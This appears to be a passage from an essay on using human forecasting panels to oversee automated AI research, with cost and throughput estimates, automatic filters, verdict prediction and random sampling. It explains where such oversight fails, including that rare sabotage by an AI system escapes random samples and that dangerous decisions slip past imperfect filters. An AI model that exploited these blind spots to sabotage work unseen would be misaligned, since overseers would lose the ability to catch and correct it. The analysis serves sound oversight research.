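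AI may eventually make causal questions easier to answer. Alexander explains that a forecaster can approach such a question by making a conditional forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. But the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

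### How many decisions could a panel review?

Even an excellent panel would be too slow for most oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A rough calculation shows how large this gap could be if human panels did all the oversight.

In spring 2026, ten Metaculus Pros answered 99 questions in about four months, or roughly 300 a year. A panel could work faster. The superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' experiment typically took 135 minutes to answer ten questions, or 13.5 minutes per question. If ten people each worked at that speed for 1,600 hours a year, and all of them answered every question, the panel would answer about 7,100 questions a year.

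The estimated number of decisions is based on the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each agent made one decision an hour that deserved review, the total would be 880,000, but the true figure could be many times higher or lower. The table also includes the case where an automatic filter sends only one decision in a thousand to the panel.

| Panel | Time to review all 880,000 | Time to review the filtered 880 |
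|---|---|---|
| Metaculus pace (300 a year) | About 2,900 years | About 3 years |
| Fast, full-time (7,100 a year) | About 124 years | About 6 weeks |

If panel members earn $50 an hour, the fast panel costs about $112 per question. Reviewing every decision would cost about $99 million, and reviewing only the filtered ones would cost about $99,000. These figures exclude recruitment, management and the time panel members need to learn about the work. Alexander estimates that hiring a superforecaster team for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $5,000 a question, reviewing even the filtered decisions would cost $4.4 million.

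The filter makes the work manageable, but the panel can only catch dangerous decisions that the filter passes on. If 88 of the 880,000 decisions are dangerous and the filter flags 90% of them, about nine will never reach the panel, however good its judgment is.

Another way to save time is to have forecasters predict what a trusted judge would conclude. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial by Gooen and colleagues in which two groups of forecasters predicted what the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would conclude about the accuracy of historical claims. Van Nostrand then evaluated only a random sample. The forecasters didn't know which claims were in the sample, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously. In principle, this method could extend one researcher's judgment to thousands of claims.

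AI forecasters could predict a panel's verdict on every decision while the panel reviews a sample. This resembles Christiano's scheme, in which a model learns to predict the answers of an amplified human. Predicting the verdicts extends the panel's judgment to more decisions without improving it, because a forecaster that predicts the panel perfectly will also predict its mistakes.

Random samples are good for finding common faults but not rare ones. If 1% of an AI system's decisions are bad, a panel that reviews 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. If one in 10,000 is bad, the chance is only 3%. A panel can therefore sample a system's decisions to check whether they are generally sound, but it needs another method to find a rare act of sabotage.

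Human panels are better suited to infrequent, important decisions that can be made slowly, such as whether to deploy a new model, let agents use sensitive systems or rely on a particular automatic monitor. If a company released ten models a year, a panel working at the Metaculus pace could answer 20 questions about each one and still have time to spare. One question might be whether outside testers will find a way around a model's safeguards within 60 days. Questions like this resolve soon enough to show which panel members are accurate, but they concern AI capabilities, which forecasters with excellent general records have predicted badly.
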